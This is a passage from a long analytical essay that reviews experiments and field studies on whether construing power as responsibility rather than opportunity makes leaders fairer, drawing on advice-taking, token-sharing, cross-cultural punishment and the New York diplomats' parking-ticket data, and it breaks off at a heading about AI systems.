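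Most of these experiments come from Kai Sassenberg, Annika Scholl and a small group of colleagues in Germany and the Netherlands. Their participants took advice, gambled, gave speeches and shared tokens, but none had a sum close to 60,000 dollars to distribute.

### How experimenters change the construal

In one method, managers recall and describe a time at work when their power felt like a responsibility, perhaps because their decisions had serious consequences for others, or a time when it gave them opportunities, such as carrying out a plan or getting other people to do things.

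Another method changes the construal by changing how the job is described. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, made students "captains" of two-person teams. They told some captains that they had the "possibility and liberty" to determine the team's answer, and others that doing so was their task.

Sassenberg, Ellemers and Scheepers used a third method in 2012, which Scholl and colleagues describe in their review. Participants imagined sitting on the organising committee of a sports event and judged twelve possible measures. One was a thorough security check, which would reduce the risk of a terrorist attack but disturb the athletes' preparations. In the opportunity condition, participants judged whether each measure would help the event succeed. In the responsibility condition, they judged whether it was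 ethically responsible.

The sports task changes more than the construal of power, because someone who has just answered twelve ethical questions is likely to be thinking about ethics, however she construes power. The memory task has a milder form of the same problem, since its examples of responsibility mention consequences for other people while its examples of opportunity mention using them. The job descriptions have less of this problem, because De Wit and colleagues wrote both versions so that the captain's decisions affected the captain and the teammate alike.

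### Taking advice

Powerful people often ignore advice, and De Wit and colleagues expected those who felt responsible to ignore it less. In one experiment, managers and other professionals in Chile and the Netherlands estimated the price of a luxury holiday, a set of office furniture and an MBA. They then recalled a responsibility, an opportunity or, in the control group, their last working day. Afterwards they saw an expert's estimates beside their own and could revise their answers. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the expert:

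weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a manager first prices the holiday at 2,000 euros, the expert says 3,000 and the manager settles on 2,600, the weight is 600 divided by 1,000, or 0.6. A manager who ignores the expert scores 0, and one who adopts the expert's figure scores 1.

In the other experiment, student captains made similar estimates and received advice by webcam from a teammate, who was in fact working for the researchers. The table shows the differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Stars mark the statistically significant ones.

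| Participants | Responsibility minus opportunity | Responsibility minus control | Opportunity minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 managers and professionals | 0.43* | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| 72 students | 0.66* | 1.00* | 0.34 |

People who thought of responsibility took the most advice in both experiments, though they felt no less confident in their own estimates. The captains given the responsibility description rated the advice as more valuable, and De Wit and colleagues think this is why they followed it. But the captains gave these ratings after deciding, so some may have rated the advice highly because they had taken it.

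Because the control groups did not differ reliably from the opportunity groups, De Wit and colleagues conclude that power-holders think of opportunity unless something prompts them to think of responsibility. Their data support this less well than they suggest. Among the managers, the control group did not differ reliably from the responsibility group either. The students also rated whether being captain felt more like an opportunity or a responsibility, on a scale where 4 meant both equally. The control group averaged 4.23 and even the opportunity group averaged 4.26, so both leaned slightly towards responsibility.

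De Wit and colleagues also surveyed 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel and asked subordinates to rate how well their supervisors took advice. Supervisors who mainly saw their power as responsibility received better ratings, but only if they also felt powerful. These ratings are more useful than self-reports because they depend on how the supervisors behaved at work. But the analysis tested an interaction in a sample of 49 with nine control variables, and such results often fail to replicate.

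Combining the three studies gives a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.71. So the effect is probably real, but its size could be anywhere from small to fairly large.

Taking advice is a behaviour, so it is better evidence than a statement of intent, but it is not the same as generosity. The advice in both experiments was correct, and the best student team stood to win 25 euros, so even a completely selfish captain should have taken it. Similarly, a department head might listen carefully to her staff to find out how little each would accept.

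If their team won, the captains also had the power to divide the 25 euros, much like a small bonus fund. De Wit and colleagues report only how the captains used the advice, not how they would have shared the money.

### Gambling and sharing

The evidence on selfishness comes mainly from three studies by Scheepers and colleagues (2020). According to Scholl and colleagues, managers in the first study wrote about either the responsibilities or the opportunities of their own posts, then inflated balloons on a computer screen. They earned a token for each pump but lost the tokens if the balloon burst. The managers who had written about responsibilities took fewer risks in the first blocks of the task. If the difference disappeared after that, the effect lasted only minutes.

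Students in the second study did the sports task and then divided tokens with an imaginary partner, who could refuse the offer. If the partner refused, powerful students would still receive 90% of what they had claimed, while students without power would get nothing. In the third study, a powerful player alone decided how to divide the tokens. The instructions described this as either an "opportunity and freedom" or a "task and responsibility".

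In both games, powerful players who thought of opportunity were more selfish than those who thought of responsibility. They also took more risks in the gambling tasks that followed. In the second study, students without power offered fair shares under either construal, but they had a practical reason to be fair because they would have received nothing if their offer had been refused. Their construal could therefore make little difference to their offers, so this result does not show that construal matters only to the powerful.

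People who share tokens give up something of their own, so these games are the closest of the experiments to the bonus fund. They also do little to rule out the possibility that the instructions told people how to behave. Students in the second study had just judged twelve measures on ethical grounds, and players in the third had just read that dividing the tokens was their responsibility. Scholl and colleagues give no sample sizes or effect sizes for the three studies and describe the first two samples as relatively small.

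An older pair of experiments by De Cremer and van Dijk depends less on the word "responsibility". In the first, leaders appointed by the experimenter took more of a shared resource than followers did. Leaders who believed their followers had elected them felt more responsible and took no more than followers did. In the second, appointed leaders shared as much as elected ones when the researchers mentioned responsibility to them.

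This result may mean that the elected leaders felt they owed something to the people who chose them, or that they worried about what those people would think. A further experiment by Scheepers, Ellemers and Sassenberg suggests that such worries can matter. Leaders of high-status groups made safer choices than leaders of low-status groups when they knew they would have to answer for the results. Without that accountability, the difference tended to reverse. If responsibility mainly means expecting to answer for one's decisions, it will not restrain a department head whose list nobody checks.

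### The cost to the person in charge

People who feel responsible may also feel more stress. When people face a demanding task, they compare its demands with their resources for meeting them. If they think they can cope, their heart pumps more blood and their arteries relax, a state psychologists call challenge. If they doubt they can cope, their heart also works harder but their arteries tighten, so little or no extra blood gets through. Psychologists call this state threat.

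Scholl, De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *The Burden of Power*, tested whether how people construe power affects this response. In the first two experiments, participants described how they felt about a coming task. In the other two, sensors recorded heart activity and blood pressure during a speech. Higher scores in the table mean more challenge and less threat, but the questionnaire scores cannot be compared with the physiological ones.

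| Participants | Task | Power as opportunity | Power as responsibility | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 adults online | Imagined investment decisions | 0.88 | 0.28 | Low power: 0.26 (opportunity), 0.97 (responsibility) |
| 135 students | Intelligence test | 2.79 | 1.33 | Low power: 1.43 |
| 81 students | Speech about a personal experience of power | 0.51 | −0.18 | Low power: −0.27 |
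| 54 students | Speech about the team's estimates | 0.52 | −0.71 | High power, no construal: 0.16 |

Powerful people who thought of opportunity felt more challenge and less threat in all four experiments. In the second and third, those who thought of responsibility responded much like people without power, although they reported feeling far more powerful. The word "responsibility" does not seem stressful in itself, because it had the opposite effect on the low-power assistants in the first experiment. The assistants may have been glad that their work mattered, while the managers may have worried about having the final say.

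Several of these differences are statistically weak. In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups of managers was not significant (p = 0.075), and in the third, the test comparing the opportunity group with the other two just missed significance (p = 0.060). Across the experiments, the correlations between construal and challenge averaged between 0.22 and 0.27, except for a weaker one for arterial resistance. These are equivalent to roughly half a standard deviation, about the same as the effect on advice. But the two bodies of evidence overlap, because the 54 students in the last experiment also took part in De Wit and colleagues' study of team captains.

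If these results hold outside the laboratory, a head who treats the fund as a responsibility will find dividing it harder than one who treats it as an opportunity. Scholl and colleagues warn that a leader who feels responsible can keep weighing options in the hope of making everyone happy, which may frustrate staff waiting for a decision. They also think that years of such stress could harm a leader's health, but the experiments recorded only a few minutes of speech.

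Responsibility also makes power less attractive. In the four experiments by Sassenberg, Ellemers and Scheepers, participants who did the ethical version of the sports task found high power less appealing. The researchers used a word-recognition task as well as direct questions, so the finding does not rest only on what participants were willing to admit. The effect was strongest among people striving for self-fulfilment.

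A company that advertised the job of department head as a duty might therefore lose some ambitious applicants. This might benefit the company if they were the dominant people whom Kim and Guinote found more willing to cheat, but it could just as easily lose honest people who would have enjoyed the job and done it well. Participants in these experiments rated the appeal of power but did not apply for jobs, so the results cannot show who would stay away.

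### What makes people notice the responsibility

Experimenters can also make people feel responsible without mentioning responsibility. In three experiments, Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (*A matter of focus*, 2017) asked students to write about something good, such as passing a test or moving to another city, that had happened either to them or to somebody they knew. Some of the students then received power in an unrelated setting, where they organised a sports event, managed an assistant or helped decide who won a contest.

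The experiments had 76, 85 and 89 participants. In each, powerful students felt more responsible if they had written about someone else (a combined correlation of 0.24). Students without power showed no reliable effect. Writing about someone else shifted the powerful students' attention but did not make them feel closer to the people under them.

In the last experiment, some students described the other person's experience as though they were in that person's place. This did little to make those with power feel responsible. The researchers suggest that people who imagine themselves in someone else's position begin by thinking about themselves. If so, a head would do better to ask what a smaller bonus would mean for the analyst than how she would feel in his place. However, the groups were small, and the difference between the two ways of thinking about another person was not significant (p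 = 0.090).

Face-to-face contact may help for a similar reason. Scholl and colleagues describe two studies in which managers who expected to meet an assistant in person felt more responsible than those who expected to work with one online. A department head who knows her staff only from video calls may more easily forget that they depend on her.

How strongly leaders identify with their group also matters. Among leaders who identified strongly with their organisation, those who felt more powerful also felt more responsible. Among those who identified weakly, the more powerful felt less responsible and were more tolerant of people who misused power for their own ends. An experiment with students produced a similar pattern for responsibility. This suggests that a head who thinks of the department as "we" is less likely to treat the fund as her own. But the findings don't show how she would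 treat outsiders, and a leader who feels responsible for her own group might take from other groups to benefit it.

Having real subordinates also seems to affect how people use power. *The prosocial side of power* (Tost and Johnson, 2019) distinguishes actual control over subordinates from the feeling of being powerful. Tost and Johnson found that actual control makes people aware that others depend on them and brings with it a norm of using power kindly, so they feel responsible and show solidarity with their subordinates. The feeling of power did not have these effects. Experiments in which people only remember having power may therefore miss one of the main reasons leaders behave well.

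People can also feel responsible for selfish reasons. In a Chinese review of how power in organisations promotes helpful behaviour, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that responsibility comes partly from leaders' thoughts about their own needs, including the need to keep their power. A leader who depends on her staff's goodwill to keep her post has a reason to look after them, but she loses that reason if her post is secure.

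These studies mostly measured how responsible people felt rather than what they did. Some of the statements, such as "I need to take care of others' needs", would also measure general concern for other people.

### Power that comes from other people

The elected leaders in De Cremer and van Dijk's experiments owed their power to their followers. Gobel and colleagues examined this difference by studying people's beliefs about where their power came from.

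In three studies with 926 participants, power-holders who saw their power as entrusted to them were more inclined than those who saw it as achieved to take another person's perspective and feel what that person felt. They also showed stronger altruistic tendencies. Because the comparison is between these two views, the differences could come from a benefit of seeing power as entrusted, a harmful effect of seeing it as achieved, or both.

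The result also concerns "tendencies", and someone can be inclined to help without giving up any money. A head who sympathises with the analyst, for example, may still keep 25,000 dollars. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how power-holders think of others than about how they would divide a fund.

Gobel and colleagues suggest that organisations could train future leaders to see power as reciprocal. This is probably easier than changing how people win promotion. A company could tell a new head that her colleagues recommended her, if that is true, and name the people who now depend on her. But if repeated often enough, such a message might become a formality that nobody listens to.

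### The same power, different orientations

Other researchers remind people of power without trying to change their construals, and test whether people with different cultural orientations respond differently. Their method resembles Chen and colleagues' experiment with the professor's chair, but uses the orientations that matter most to the cultural view.

Torelli and Shavitt ran two such studies in *The impact of power on information processing depends on cultural orientation* (2011). They reasoned that someone who wants power for status can rely on stereotypes because she does not need to know much about the people below her, whereas someone who wants power to help others has to learn what each of them needs. For example, a department head who wants status might assume that a quiet analyst lacks ambition and forget the project he led in the spring. A head who wants to help others would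 remember the project because it did not fit her first impression of him.

Torelli and Shavitt tested this with information about products. When they led people to think of power as status, those with a strong vertical individualist orientation recognised facts that matched their expectations of a product better than facts that did not. When they led people to think of power as help, those with a strong horizontal collectivist orientation remembered the unexpected facts better.

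Reminders of power affect how people think, and the effect depends on their orientation, as the combined view would predict. But the researchers measured orientation and did not create it, so something correlated with it could explain the results. Participants also had no reason to be fair to a product. They gave up nothing by remembering an unexpected fact about one, whereas a head who remembers the analyst's project may have to pay him for it.

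Workplace research gives some support to the same idea. The Rotterdam School of Management describes studies of voluntary help in organisations by Marius van Dijke and three colleagues, in which power made less selfish people more helpful. But these people already differed in how selfish they were, so the finding does not show that changing a selfish person's construal would make her generous.

### Instructions, samples and time

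Some of the evidence weighs against the possible objection that experimenters who use the word "responsibility" are simply telling people to be good. No estimate of the price of a holiday is obviously virtuous, and few participants could deliberately control their arteries. The effect also carried over to an intelligence test unrelated to the participants' roles, which would be surprising if they were only following instructions.

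These answers apply to advice and stress, which have little to do with selfishness. The evidence on sharing, which matters most for the bonus fund, is the most vulnerable to the criticism. This may not matter to a company, which would welcome a sentence in a contract that made its managers fairer for whatever reason, but it matters for a theory of culture, because obeying an instruction is different from having a view of what power is for.

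Another weakness is that many of the experiments had fewer than 30 people in each group, and several key results fell just above or below the usual threshold for significance. The researchers partly addressed this by combining their own studies, which gives a more precise estimate, but one that would be too high if failed experiments were never published. Because the same few people designed most of the tasks, a replication by a different team, with real money and several hundred participants, would add more than another small study.

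Nobody has shown how long the effects last either. In the experiments, participants usually read a role description or recalled an event and then responded within the same session. A department head might read that the fund is her responsibility when she takes the job in January, but not divide it until December. By then she will have heard much else about what heads deserve, some of it from other heads. De Wit and colleagues' survey measured how supervisors usually thought about their power, but only once.

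### From construal to culture

The experiments make one part of the cultural view more plausible. If a single sentence about responsibility affects how people use advice, years of hearing similar things from parents, teachers and managers could too. The experiments also fit Oyserman's assumption that everyone can think in both individualist and collectivist ways, since Western participants could evidently think of power as responsibility without a Confucian education.

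But showing that construal can change conduct does not show that it explains the differences between countries. Doubling heads' salaries would probably change what they did with the fund, but that would not show that salaries explain why heads in Seoul and Chicago behave differently. Researchers would also have to show that the two groups construe power differently and that the difference in conduct shrinks when they control for construal.

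A more direct test, based on the experiments, would remind some heads in Seoul and Chicago of responsibility, remind others of opportunity, and give the rest no reminder. If people in Seoul already think of power as responsibility, heads there who receive no reminder should take about as much advice as those reminded of responsibility, while a reminder of opportunity should have a large effect. In Chicago, heads who receive no reminder should take about as much advice as those reminded of opportunity.

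De Wit and colleagues' experiment with managers offers a rough version of this comparison. Hofstede's scores put Chile among the more collectivist countries and the Netherlands among the more individualist ones, yet the pattern of advice-taking was similar in both. The results therefore don't suggest that the Chilean managers already thought of power as responsibility. But with about 40 managers per condition in Chile and 30 in the Netherlands, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference, and results from Chile may not apply to East Asia.

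Sasaki's experiment in Japan is harder to fit with the theory, because recalling power made participants bolder. It should not have done so if Japanese people think of power as responsibility and responsibility makes powerful people cautious. Perhaps the participants thought of power as opportunity, as De Wit and colleagues' Western participants supposedly did, or perhaps recalling power makes people bolder whatever they think power is for.

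## Whether a culture of responsibility has less abuse

Even if department heads in Seoul feel more responsible for their staff than heads in Chicago do, they don't necessarily treat their staff better, because they could describe mistreatment and favoritism as duty. A head who feels answerable for an analyst's career might shout at him over a late report, cut his bonus to teach him a lesson, and use the money to hire a nephew she promised her sister she would look after.

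Abuse of power means using power to gain at the expense of the people subject to it, or to harm them without justification. A sense of responsibility should make a leader less inclined to take her staff's money. It may do less to protect her staff from harm, because she can easily use responsibility to justify harshness. Gobel and Miyamoto count even anger and punishment among the ways a leader can serve the group, and they warn against expecting other-oriented leaders to be friendly or accommodating.

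### Punishment by people of high status

Ko Kuwabara, Siyu Yu, Alice Lee and Adam Galinsky tested how status affects punishment in *Status Decreases Dominance in the West but Increases Dominance in the East* (2016). In their first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Power and Punishment*, 60 Americans and 72 Indians joined what they believed were online teams. Each participant supervised two workers simulated by a computer program. In every round, the workers divided their hours between a team project and personal projects that benefited only themselves. The supervisor could deduct a small part of a worker's earnings for spending too long on personal projects.

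The researchers told some supervisors that they had got the job by chance and had the same rank as the workers. They told the others that they had got it through their scores on a leadership test, which gave them high status. Americans punished less often when they had high status, while Indians punished more often.

In the second experiment, about 200 students at universities in the United States and China both played the game and supervised it. High status again led the Americans to punish less, and it led the Chinese to punish more. In the third experiment, all the participants were Asian Americans, and the effect of status depended on whether the researchers had reminded them of their Asian or their American identity. Differences in law or wages between countries cannot explain that result.

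Kuwabara and colleagues found that feeling respected accounted for the effect of status in each country, but in opposite directions. In Columbia Business School's *Power Plays* (2016), Kuwabara explains that Western managers tend to earn more respect by holding back their power than by using it. Those who are already respected avoid punishing people because they don't want to lose that respect. Managers in Asian cultures are more likely to earn respect by asserting their power, so being respected encourages them to use it.

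All the supervisors in the first experiment could take workers' earnings, whatever their status, so the experiment shows how respect affects people who have power, not how power affects people. The high-status supervisors also believed they had earned their posts, while the others believed they had been lucky, so confidence in their own judgement may have affected how they behaved. The groups were also small, averaging 33 people for each combination of country and status.

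### Whether punishing free-riders is abuse

A supervisor who fines a worker for spending his hours on personal projects may be protecting the teammates he is free-riding on. If so, the high-status Indians and Chinese were doing more of their duty, and the high-status Americans less. If Kuwabara is right that the Americans held back partly to protect their own standing, their leniency was hardly a sign of concern for others.

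Psychologists disagree about how to interpret the Asian results. Kuwabara and his colleagues write that people of high status use dominance "not for personal ends but to maintain and reinforce hierarchical relations". But the people at the top of a hierarchy usually gain most from preserving it. Gobel and Miyamoto think the punishment may help the whole group by discouraging free-riding. Masuda and colleagues suggest that vertical collectivism gives people of high status a privilege over others, which lets them enjoy dominance.

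Some evidence favours the idea of duty. In a study that Gobel and Miyamoto describe, working adults in Japan and the United States imagined having a dominant leader or a prestigious one. The Japanese, but not the Americans, felt more secure under the dominant leader, because they thought such a person had more power to punish free-riders. *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third‐Party Punishment and Compensation* compared China and the United States and found that collectivism went with greater willingness both to punish wrongdoers and to compensate their victims. A taste for dominance would not explain the compensation. But the participants were responding to written judicial cases, not dealing with subordinates of their own, and the researchers did not measure their motives.

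*Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* tested whether people punish to stop others from cheating or to raise their own relative standing. People who want standing should also punish partners who have not stolen anything, and should punish thieves more heavily when the theft leaves the punisher worse off than the thief. Participants in India did both. However, they were dealing with equals, and people with an official duty to keep order might punish for different reasons.

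The defence of punishment as duty also assumes that punishment works. *Punishment*, a review of its uses, cites an analysis of 18 societies in which the possibility of punishment increased cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. The analysis also found signs that journals had favoured studies with positive results. A supervisor in a low-trust workplace may sincerely believe that her fines keep her team cooperating when they have very little effect.

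Public approval also does not settle whether a culture of responsibility has less abuse. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* cites earlier research in which people in countries with large power distance and low individualism were more likely to approve of physically confronting someone who failed to cooperate. They may approve because confrontation protects the group, or because they are used to seeing the strong push others around.

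Researchers could learn more from Kuwabara's game by recording whom the supervisors fine. A dutiful supervisor should leave hard workers alone and stop fining a free-rider once he improves. A domineering one might also fine a good worker who answers back. The first experiment could not show this difference because the program made the workers respond the same way every time. Similarly, a department head may be right to cut the bonus of someone who left his work to colleagues, but if she never has to give her reasons, her staff cannot tell whether the cut is fair or motivated by a grudge.

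### Rank and anger

People can also use rank to hurt others without taking anything from them. *Social Status and Anger Expression* (Jiyoung Park, Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues, 2013) compared 1,054 American adults with 1,027 adults in the Tokyo area. Participants rated how often they did things like slam doors or make nasty remarks when they were furious. The researchers measured objective status by education and occupation, and subjective status by where participants placed themselves on a ladder of social standing. The table shows how each kind of status correlated with expressing anger, with a star marking statistically significant results.

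| Measure of status | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Education and occupation | 0.15* | 0.02 |
| Place on the ladder | −0.02 | −0.10* |

Jiyoung Park and colleagues found that Japanese people with more education and better jobs expressed more anger, while among Americans it was those who placed themselves low on the social ladder who did. Frustration in the past month accounted for most of the link between low status and anger in the United States. In Japan, having more say in decisions at work accounted for about half of the link between high status and anger. They conclude that Americans express anger mainly to vent frustration, whereas high rank in Japan brings an "anger privilege", or permission to break a general rule against showing anger.

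The Japanese respondents came from the same survey that Miyamoto and colleagues later used to show that people of higher status described themselves as more sympathetic and supportive. The two research teams measured status somewhat differently, but care and anger both seem to increase with rank in Tokyo. This is consistent with a leader being both benevolent and authoritarian. It also suggests that a society can teach its leaders responsibility and still give them its own kinds of entitlement.

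But these correlations are small, and high-ranking people in Japan were not unusually angry by American standards. On a scale from 8 to 32, the average was 12.17 in Japan and 12.79 in the United States. Someone in Japan whose objective status was one standard deviation above average would score about 12.7, close to the American average, so high rank there seems to relax a restraint that most Americans never had.

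The survey also had no question about whom people were angry with. A manager in Tokyo might slam doors at home and be polite to his staff. The questions about authority mostly concerned control over one's own work, such as choosing which tasks to do, so a skilled engineer with no subordinates could score high. Only a study of what managers say and do to their subordinates could show whether rank in Japan leads to more abuse.

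### Strict leaders in India and China

Research on paternalistic leadership is more directly about the relationship between managers and staff. Management researchers divide this style into benevolence, moral example and authoritarian control. Gobel and Miyamoto report that it is associated with job satisfaction in India but not in the United States. A combined score for the three parts cannot show which of them Indian employees like. They may value benevolence, such as help when a parent is ill, and only tolerate authoritarian control, such as shouting.

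Abusive supervision is a boss's persistent hostility towards subordinates, such as ridiculing them in front of colleagues. Researchers generally believe that it lowers subordinates' well-being. Gobel and Miyamoto cite a study in which it did not lower the well-being of employees in China, because they saw their leaders differently and placed more emphasis on the difference in power between leaders and subordinates.

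This finding concerns how people respond to abuse, not how common it is. The study attributes their response to the gap in power, not to anything the boss did for them, so acceptance of rank seems to excuse the behaviour. An employee who expects bosses to be harsh may take an insult less personally than one who expects respect, and this may spare him some distress but not other losses. If the head in Seoul humiliates the analyst and then cuts his bonus by 3,000 dollars for no good reason, the analyst loses the money however calmly he takes it.

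### Care as a reason for control

Someone who is responsible for other people's welfare can easily come to believe that she should make their decisions. The head might refuse the analyst a transfer, saying he is not ready, when she also needs him to stay. If she believes he is not ready, she has no reason to question her refusal.

Defenders of responsibility can reply that the ideal itself limits a leader's power. A paternalistic leader is supposed to be benevolent and set a moral example, so one who only gives orders fails by her own society's standards. When the Confucian philosopher Mencius was asked whether a subject may kill his ruler, he answered that a tyrant who had destroyed benevolence and righteousness was a mere fellow and no longer a king. This standard lets people criticise a bad leader for betraying her duty, which is harder if they think power is her reward for winning.

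That ideal protects the analyst only if somebody can hold the head to it. If staff cannot remove the head or even see her list, they can condemn her for falling short of it but cannot make her follow it.

### Duty to one's own people

Responsibility can also be too narrow. A leader whose duty is mainly to people connected to her may give her nephew a job that a stranger deserved. In the *Analects*, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that among his people, uprightness means that fathers cover up for sons and sons for fathers. The sheep's owner, who is outside the family, might consider this unfair.

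Defenders can answer that Confucian duties belong to offices as well as families. A minister who appoints his nephew out of family duty still fails in his duty as a minister. Imperial China took this conflict between family and office seriously enough to forbid officials from serving in their home provinces, where relatives and friends would expect favours. Nepotism also occurs in societies that speak of merit. Still, the makers of the Chinese rule evidently did not trust a sense of duty to resolve the conflict.

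Narrow loyalty may also weaken people's sense of personal guilt. In *Greasing the Palm* (2011), Nina Mazar and Pankaj Aggarwal studied why people in some countries are more willing to bribe international business partners. They looked for correlations across 21 of the world's most economically influential countries, according to Rotman School of Management's *Greased Palm Psychology*, and ran a laboratory experiment. Collectivism was associated with more willingness to bribe, and a weaker sense of responsibility for one's own actions accounted for the link. Mazar says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Greased Palm Psychology* that collectivism may promote bribery "by diffusing responsibility".

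This is compatible with the claim by Zhong and colleagues that interdependent people connect power with responsibility, because the two findings concern different kinds of responsibility. One is caring for a group, and the other is answering for what one does on its behalf. A manager may pay a bribe to win a contract because she feels responsible for her staff and the contract will save their jobs. She may also feel less personally to blame because she did it for the company and her colleagues knew about it.

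The study is weaker evidence about abuse of power. The person who offers a bribe often has less power than the official who takes it, and the result doesn't show how either of them treats subordinates. The comparison also covers only 21 countries, which makes it hard to separate collectivism from wealth, the quality of the courts and local business practice. The experiment helps with that problem, but it could not reproduce the risks of a real bribe. Japan also fits the explanation poorly, since people there tend to blame managers even for failures the managers had no direct part in.

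### Help that keeps people dependent

A responsible leader can also help people in a way that keeps them beneath her. Nadler (2002), in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, proposed that a high-status group may do this to establish its dominance, and Knab and colleagues took up the idea in their experiments in Germany and Israel. Psychologists distinguish dependency-oriented help, which keeps people dependent, from autonomy-oriented help, which makes them self-sufficient.

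*Antecedents and consequences of autonomy- and dependency-oriented help toward refugees* reports a survey of 143 Germans. Those with paternalistic beliefs gave more dependency-oriented help, which was linked to concern for their nation's moral image. They also gave less autonomy-oriented help, which was linked to a lower opinion of refugees' competence. In a second study of 80 refugees and 94 Germans, both groups thought autonomy-oriented help had more potential to change society.

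Defenders can point out that people in trouble often need a problem solved at once. A refugee needs somewhere to sleep before he needs a language course, and an analyst who cannot pay his rent this month will be glad of a bonus, even if he really needs a raise. The head may also have no authority to raise salaries. So a single act of help reveals little about her motives, and whether she passes up chances to make him independent reveals more. These studies took place in Germany and Israel, so they give no reason to think the problem is peculiar to East Asia or collectivist societies.

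### Diplomats who could ignore parking fines

For several years, New York City unintentionally tested how often powerful people abuse their position when they have something to gain, which questionnaires and games cannot show. The police could ticket the cars of diplomats at the United Nations, but the diplomats had immunity, so the city could not make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over 18 million dollars.

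Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared diplomats from 149 countries. They treated illegal parking as minor corruption, defining corruption as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". They measured corruption in the diplomats' home countries with an index that combines surveys of experts and investors.

Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more tickets unpaid. The simple correlation was a modest 0.18, but the link was clearer once Fisman and Miguel allowed for the size of each mission. A change from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets. National income, region, officials' pay at home and the number of cars did not explain the link. It also held for tickets issued late at night and far from the United Nations, when diplomats were unlikely to be working, and for cars that blocked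 fire hydrants.

The results can be compared with the types of culture in the scheme that Torelli and Shavitt use. The table lists all the example countries from that scheme except the United States, and shows the average number of unpaid tickets per diplomat per year before the city could enforce its fines. Higher scores on the index mean more corruption.

| Country | Type of culture | Unpaid tickets | Corruption index |
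|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Horizontal collectivism | 30.3 | −0.10 |
| India | Vertical collectivism | 6.2 | 0.17 |
| South Korea | Vertical collectivism | 0.4 | −0.11 |
| Japan | Vertical collectivism | 0.0 | −1.16 |
| France | Vertical individualism | 6.2 | −1.75 |
| United Kingdom | Vertical individualism | 0.0 | −2.33 |
| Australia | Horizontal individualism | 0.0 | −2.21 |
| Norway | Horizontal individualism | 0.0 | −2.35 |
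| Sweden | Horizontal individualism | 0.0 | −2.55 |

Among these nine countries, the type of culture is a poor guide to who abused this privilege. Japan's good record fits a theory that connects East Asia with responsibility, but Britain's record is just as good, and Britain is supposed to have a personalized idea of power. Brazil is the standard example of a country that sees power as a means of helping others, yet its 33 diplomats have by far the worst record in the table. But nine countries are too few to prove much, and a Brazilian diplomat may feel strong duties to people at home and none to New Yorkers.

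### What enforcement changed

In October 2002, the State Department allowed the city to take diplomatic licence plates from cars with three or more unpaid violations. The city had already penalised 30 countries as a warning to others. Unpaid tickets then fell by more than 98%. The average Egyptian diplomat went from 141 unpaid tickets a year to one every three years, and the average Kuwaiti diplomat from 249 a year to one every six or seven years.

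Fisman and Miguel conclude that both norms and enforcement matter, and that enforcement had the larger effect here. The change had no comparison group, but the fall was so steep and coincided so closely with the change that it is hard to attribute to anything else. Parking is also unusually easy to police, because an officer can see the car. A company that wanted the same result from its department heads would have to find out how they had divided their funds and then decide whether each split was fair.

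The diplomats also broke the rules more often the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level. Fisman and Miguel put the average increase at 8.4% a month, but they label the variable in their table as the logarithm of months, which would make the increase about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubled. The difference between diplomats from more and less corrupt countries was also no longer significant when Fisman and Miguel followed the same individuals over time in a simpler model. If the pattern is real, people can bring restraint from home and gradually lose it in a place where nobody enforces the rules. For example, a department head might handle her first bonus fund scrupulously but become less careful with later ones if nobody checks.

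### Why corruption does not reveal what people think power is for

Widespread corruption in a country doesn't prove that people there see power as entitlement, because officials also take bribes when their pay is too low to live on, the courts are weak, or they are unlikely to get caught. A customs officer may think that his office exists to serve the public and still take money because his superior demands a share and would dismiss him if he had none to give. An officer in a less corrupt country may feel entitled to much more than his salary but never dare to take it.

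Confucian teaching has influenced Singapore, Japan, South Korea, China and Vietnam, yet their scores on the corruption index that Fisman and Miguel used were −2.50, −1.16, −0.11, 0.14 and 0.60 respectively. These scores span about three standard deviations, or most of the distance between the cleanest and the most corrupt countries in the study. A shared idea of duty cannot explain these differences. Income and institutions are more likely explanations, although the five countries' versions of Confucian teaching may also differ.

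The diplomats' case avoids some of these problems. Before 2002, none of them faced enforcement, and they did similar work, mostly in offices within a mile of the United Nations. Differences in local police and courts therefore cannot explain why some parked illegally and others did not. Something they brought from home, or that still connected them to home, must have mattered.

Fisman and Miguel found little sign that diplomats followed parking rules because they feared punishment from their own governments. Such fear could have made them careful whatever they thought about their privileges. But diplomats who broke the rules early in their stay did not leave sooner, and a former city official said that missions had rarely punished anyone for parking violations. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about the problem, so public embarrassment was probably not a strong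 deterrent, at least in Europe. This evidence does not rule out private warnings from ambassadors.

Some of the diplomats' parking violations may have reflected their attitudes to the host country rather than to privilege. *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, reported that diplomats from countries with less favourable views of the United States committed more violations. The published article gave this result less weight because it did not hold up in the main statistical model and covered only 42 countries. But diplomats from countries that received American economic aid left fewer tickets unpaid.

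The count of unpaid tickets also conflates parking illegally with refusing to pay the fine. Turkish diplomats had no unpaid tickets in the data, but they parked illegally fairly often and paid their fines. Someone who breaks a rule and accepts the penalty views his position differently from someone who thinks the penalty doesn't apply to him.

Most importantly, nobody asked the diplomats what they thought their immunity was for. One diplomat may have ignored his tickets because he felt his rank entitled him to park where he liked, and another because everyone in his mission did the same, so it seemed normal even though he thought it was wrong. Immunity also differs from power over subordinates, because it protected diplomats from punishment but gave them no control over anybody's pay. To connect the parking records with how diplomats understood their power, researchers would have needed to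 ask them about their privileges when they arrived, and then check whether their answers predicted their tickets better than their nationality did.

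## Whether AI systems learn these meanings and act on them

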